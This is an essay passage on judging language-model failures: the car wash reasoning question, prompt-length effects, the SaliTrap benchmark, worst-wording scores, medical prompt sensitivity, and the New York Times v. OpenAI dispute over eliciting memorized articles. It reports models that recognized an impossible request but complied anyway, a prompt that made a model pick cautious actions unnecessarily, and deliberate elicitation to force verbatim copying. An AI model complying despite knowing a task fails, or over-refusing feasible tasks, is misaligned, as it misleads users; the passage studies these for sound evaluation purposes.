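Jo also attributes another 10 percentage points to the profile and 5 to the further background, but 20 runs are too few to support those figures. A difference as large as the one between 17 and 20 successes would arise by chance about 23% of the time.

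A few days later, InterviewMate itself recommended walking. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) traces this to its system prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. It still contained the template, but also rules about style, length and the use of exact numbers. Jo compared this prompt with the original 10-line version on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt, the model recommended driving in all 20 runs and in 100 more. With the long prompt, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

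Jo argues that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it reasoned. In one manual test, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the template, concluded that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. This example is probably not typical. In the condition with no successes, Jo's software found no replies that recognized that the car had to be there, so the reasoning in those replies apparently failed too, regardless of where the answer appeared.

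The long prompt also told the model to act as a candidate in a job interview, an odd setting for advice about a car wash. Jo did not test prompts of intermediate length or remove the instructions one at a time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of any particular instruction. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the newer model might have done well without it.

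The follow-up also corrects the earlier study. Jo reports that InterviewMate's original right answer, which prompted the research, was not reproducible, and now thinks it probably came from a particular user profile.

Neither study included a question for which walking was correct, such as the gift card question, so the template might have made the model recommend driving more often in general. However, the task statements suggest that the model did consider the car. Li and colleagues used their minimal pairs to check for this problem with three other prompts, which told the model to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model, only breaking the goal into steps with DeepSeek R1 reliably improved selectivity, raising the score by 0.041.

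Li and colleagues separately analyzed another prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the main object or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 handled real requirements about as well as before, but it chose the cautious action unnecessarily 31 percentage points more often. A test limited to questions like the original would have missed this harm.

### Noticing the problem and continuing anyway

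Some models mentioned using the car at the car wash but still recommended walking there. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior in 12 models. They call it "salience bias" when a prominent detail, such as a distance or price, distracts a model from a basic requirement of the task. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. Each includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes only if it identifies the problem and declines to produce a plan.

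The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 models passed less than 30%. Models did worse on requests with more irrelevant numbers. These pass rates do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote requests that a test model had handled well and kept versions that made it fail. They also kept up to five versions of the same basic scenario, so the 1,145 items carry less information than 1,145 independent ones would.

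In some failures, the model recognized the problem but carried out the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the items. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the same facts without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the replies identified the problem. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not apply it.

That conclusion is reasonable for the retested cases, but in those the model had already shown some awareness of the problem. DeepSeek R1, for example, noticed the problem but still complied on 16% of the items, and completed the task without objection on 60%. The experiment doesn't show whether it had the relevant knowledge for that 60%.

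Wu and colleagues also tested three instructions on two models, and all three raised the pass rate. The most effective told the model to check whether the task was feasible before starting. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so the test can't show whether the same instruction makes a model reject feasible tasks. Testing that would require paired questions like those Li and colleagues used.

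### Newer models

Opper later built a public tool that asks several models the same question at once, and users kept asking about the car wash. In Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters*, GPT-5.5 recommended driving, while Claude Opus 4.7 at first recommended walking. In another session Opper recorded, GPT-5.5 recommended walking, while Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended driving. Each poll records only one reply per model, so GPT-5.5's change could be due to chance.

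By July 2026, newer models were getting the question right. Opper recorded Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash recommending driving. Claude Fable 5 explained that the car had to be at the car wash, but also called the problem a "classic trick question".

A famous failure is hard to retest because later models may have learned the answer from online discussions, and thousands of people had discussed this question. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, said that people could no longer reproduce the failure because "It's been learned." But GPT-5.5 recommended walking, so this was not true of every model. Models can also look up the answer online. In one poll, Opper recorded Sonar Pro citing web pages about the "car wash test" and explaining that most AI models fail it.

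Less familiar questions better show whether a model has overcome the underlying problem. In the same poll, GPT-5.4 recommended driving to the car wash, but it answered correctly in only 47% of runs on the similar questions that Li and colleagues wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of those questions right, so their success went beyond one well-known example. For a model released since then, a new errand would be a better test, with one version that requires taking the car and another that doesn't.

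## Does a brittle failure count for less?

When a reworded prompt gets the right answer, the significance of the original failure depends on what it was supposed to show, though people often dismiss it as a fluke. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under nine of ten wordings. It scores 100% on its best wording, 90% on average and 0% on its worst. The best score measures whether the model can answer correctly at all, the average measures how often it does across these wordings, and the worst measures whether it does under every one of them.

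| Question | How a brittle failure bears on it |
|---|---|
| Can the model do the task at all? | It counts for little if the model reliably succeeds under another wording |
| How many people will the failure reach? | It counts in proportion to how often people meet the conditions that trigger it |
| Does the answer depend on something that shouldn't matter? | The change in the answer is itself the failure |
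| How badly can the model do under an unfavorable wording? | It counts in full, but only alongside the number of wordings tried |

### Evidence about ability

Saying that a model can't do something implies that it fails however the task is worded, so one wording under which it reliably succeeds refutes the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, failed the car wash question in all 20 runs with the plain prompt but usually solved it with a reasoning template, so it had the ability.

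*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024), a study of paraphrased instructions, reports a model's maximum score over many paraphrases as well as its average. The maximum is more useful to a developer, who can test many prompts and keep the best one, than to someone who types a question once and doesn't know which wording works best.

Successes need checking too, because a rewording may contain a hint, or the model may have guessed. A model that guesses among four options has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 11 tries. Repeating the successful wording would usually expose a lucky guess, since even on a question with two options, guessing would produce eight or more right answers out of ten only about 5% of the time.

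A model can also have an ability without using it dependably. A brittle failure is direct evidence against the claim that users can rely on a model. Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' set of easy questions, illustrates this with the gap between single-try and consistent scores. Even a failure under every wording tried does not prove that the ability is missing, since an untested prompt might bring it out.

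### Rare failures at scale

For harm, a single genuine occurrence shows that a failure can happen. How often it will happen depends on the failure rate and the number of conversations:

expected failures = number of conversations × failure rate

= 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

A tester who ran 1,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of not seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the number of people who use its models each week at over a billion. If each had only one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean over 10,000 failures a week.

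For a brittle failure, the overall rate has two parts:

failure rate = share of conversations with the trigger × failure rate when the trigger is present

If 1 conversation in 5,000 contains the wording that triggers a brittle failure, and the model then fails 1 time in 20, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. A robust failure with the same overall rate would affect just as many conversations, but it could affect different people. If the trigger is a phrase that people in crisis tend to use, they will receive most of the bad replies.

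A company can fairly object that a trigger almost never occurs in ordinary use, but it needs data from real conversations to support that claim. Microsoft in effect made this objection when it blamed crafted prompts for Copilot's cruel replies. Severity also matters, because a hundred wrong drug doses could kill people, while a hundred miscounted letters would do little harm.

### Medical advice that changes with phrasing

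If two replies give the same patient contradictory diagnoses, at least one is wrong, even if the correct diagnosis is unknown. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) argues that clinical models should give the same answer when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. It cites work by Hager and colleagues in which changes in phrasing shifted clinical models' performance by 8% to 50%, and changes in the order of the information shifted it by 5% to 18%.

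*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) tested two general models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) and three adapted to medical text (ClinicalBERT, BioLlama3 and BioBERT) on MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice medical questions. It used 100 questions for each of three conditions: the original wording, replaced words, and changed sentence structure. The table shows the "response rate", which the paper defines as the share of valid responses.

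| Model | Original | Replaced words | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| BioLlama3 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| BioBERT | 98.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

One example described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and breathlessness. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original prompt, but chose pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) when the sentence structure changed.

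Alkaeed writes in the abstract that models "often break down" when the sentence structure changes, but the response rate fell by only 5 or 6 percentage points. It is also unclear what that rate measures. A valid response need not be correct, yet Alkaeed counts the wrong diagnosis in the example as a failure on this measure and calls the figures accuracy in the conclusion. ClinicalBERT and BioBERT were built to analyze text, not to write replies, and Alkaeed used them without further training, so it is implausible that 98% or 99% of their answers were correct.

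Some rewordings may have changed the meaning too. Alkaeed describes one that replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope". Because of these problems and the age of the models, the study is weak evidence about how often current chatbots change their medical advice.

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) bears more directly on what patients do. It gave models documents chosen by experts, then varied whether the patient's question was framed positively or negatively. The answers shifted with the framing even though the evidence was the same, and persuasion over several turns made them less consistent. A leading question suggests an answer, so it is not a strict paraphrase. But a patient's hope that a treatment works shouldn't change the model's verdict, because it doesn't change the evidence.

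Even a neutral instruction can change whether a model answers correctly. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) includes an exam question that Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered correctly under three prompt styles and incorrectly under two. One of the failing prompts was very similar to one that worked. The researchers picked this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

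Consistency does not make advice correct. A model that recommends the same wrong dose however the question is worded gives a doctor who asks twice no warning. Two different replies can also both be reasonable when several treatments are acceptable or when the change in wording carries information. "Sharp chest pain" and "chest discomfort" may describe the same patient, but a doctor could sensibly treat them as different symptoms.

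### Judging a model by its worst wording

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, proposed scoring models by their worst result across equivalent prompts. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request, making 11 versions with the original. They took the lowest score for each request and averaged these scores across all requests. They also calculated how the results for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, would change with fewer versions.

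| Versions of each request | Average worst score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

With 11 versions, the same model scores 9.4 or 54.9 depending on which result counts. The worst score was still falling slowly at 11 versions, so other wordings could lower it further. The worst version can also differ from request to request, so the worst score doesn't measure the effect of any single prompt.

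Later work has tried to identify bad wordings in advance. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) notes that several earlier methods, including asking the model which wording it preferred, could barely do this. It found that the worst paraphrase tends to be unusually far from the original request in the model's hidden states, and that larger distances go with larger drops in performance. This may help a developer choose which wordings to test, but a distant paraphrase is also more likely to mean something different.

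The main objection to worst-wording scores is that a long enough search finds a bad wording for almost any model. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time and another fails 5% of the time, whatever the wording. If a tester tries 300 wordings on the better model and 10 on the worse one, the chance of finding at least one failure is 95% for the better model and 40% for the worse one. The comparison would probably make the worse model look better.

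Chance can also make a model look sensitive to wording when it isn't. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, whatever the wording. If a tester runs 11 wordings of each question once, the model will get all 11 right on only about 31% of questions, so its worst-wording score will be about 31%.

Testers should therefore fix the set of wordings before they see any results, use the same set for every model, and report how many they tried. They can then rerun the wording that seemed worst to rule out bad luck. Adapting the wordings to the model's replies makes sense when testing what a determined attacker could achieve, but the result still depends on the number of attempts and should not be treated as the failure rate in ordinary use.

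### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A copyright lawsuit has led to a long dispute over deliberate elicitation, which means writing prompts to obtain a particular output. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models. The New York Times (2023) filed an exhibit of 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its journalism. For each example, the newspaper gave the model the first part of an article and compared its continuation with the rest. Every continuation contained long stretches identical to the published text.

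In January 2024, OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" and suggested that the newspaper had "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts", as Fortune (2024) reported. The next month, OpenAI (2024) told the court that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said the examples had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" with "deceptive prompts", and that "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way."

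The New York Times responded in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024). It called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false" and said it had simply prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles. It argued that it had to test the model this way because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains on. In its view, the important point was what the outputs revealed about OpenAI's copying.

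The number of attempts matters much less here than for a question with two possible answers. Suppose a model that had never seen an article gave every correct next token a generous probability of 50%. Its chance of reproducing 100 tokens exactly would be about 1 in 10³⁰, so even billions of attempts would almost certainly fail. A long exact copy is therefore strong evidence that the model learned the text in training, however many prompts it took. It does not show where the text came from, because nearly all of the passages also appear on other public websites, according to OpenAI.

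However, estimating how often copying occurs requires knowing the number of attempts. If it took 20,000 prompts to obtain the 100 examples, the success rate would be only 1 in 200, even with prompts designed to produce copying. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court to order disclosure of the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

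Courts don't necessarily require the full disclosure that a good experiment does. In a separate case that authors brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to hand over their unsuccessful prompts too, but a district judge reversed that order (McGuireWoods, 2024). The district judge treated the testing as lawyers' preparation for a case, which US law generally protects from disclosure (Akin Gump, *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, 2026).

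### How often ChatGPT reproduces articles

By 2026, both sides had much larger tests. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives these results for articles from the Times and the other news publishers now suing alongside it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 0.00012% |
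| OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | No copying in more than 68,000 outputs |
| OpenAI's expert tried to force copying from 19 articles with more than 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of an article's content reproduced |
| Publishers' experts tried to force copying with more than 250 million prompts, some to models that are not public | Partial copying from under 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

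The 24 cases correspond to about 1 in 830,000 conversations. At that rate, the test with 68,000 outputs would probably have found nothing, so its clean result adds little evidence. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, the same rate would produce about 1,200 cases of copying a week. The low rate supports OpenAI's claim that users rarely receive copied articles, but not a claim that they never do. The count covers only verbatim text, but the Times also objects to close summaries.

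The publishers dispute the sample of 20 million conversations. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions of those they had requested, which they say skewed the sample. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. OpenAI was still citing it in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers' own experts also found very low rates in user chats, but that does not resolve the objection about which chats were available to search.

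The rate may also have changed over time. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before the company introduced a filter against such copying. A rate measured after the filter was introduced could be much lower than the rate before.

### Where the two sides conflict

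The two sides' original claims are compatible, because a model can store an article and almost never repeat it. The newspaper's examples show whether GPT-4 could reproduce its articles, while OpenAI's objection is about how often ordinary users would see that happen. OpenAI's own forced tests produced some copied text, so the remaining factual disagreement is mainly about how much copying occurs and whether the sampled conversations are representative.

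They also disagree about the law, and a failure rate alone can't settle that dispute. The publishers argue that copying whole articles to train models was unlawful, whether or not users ever see the text. OpenAI argues that training was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission, and cites the rarity of copied outputs as support. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial. As of November 2, 2026, they were waiting for a decision (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).
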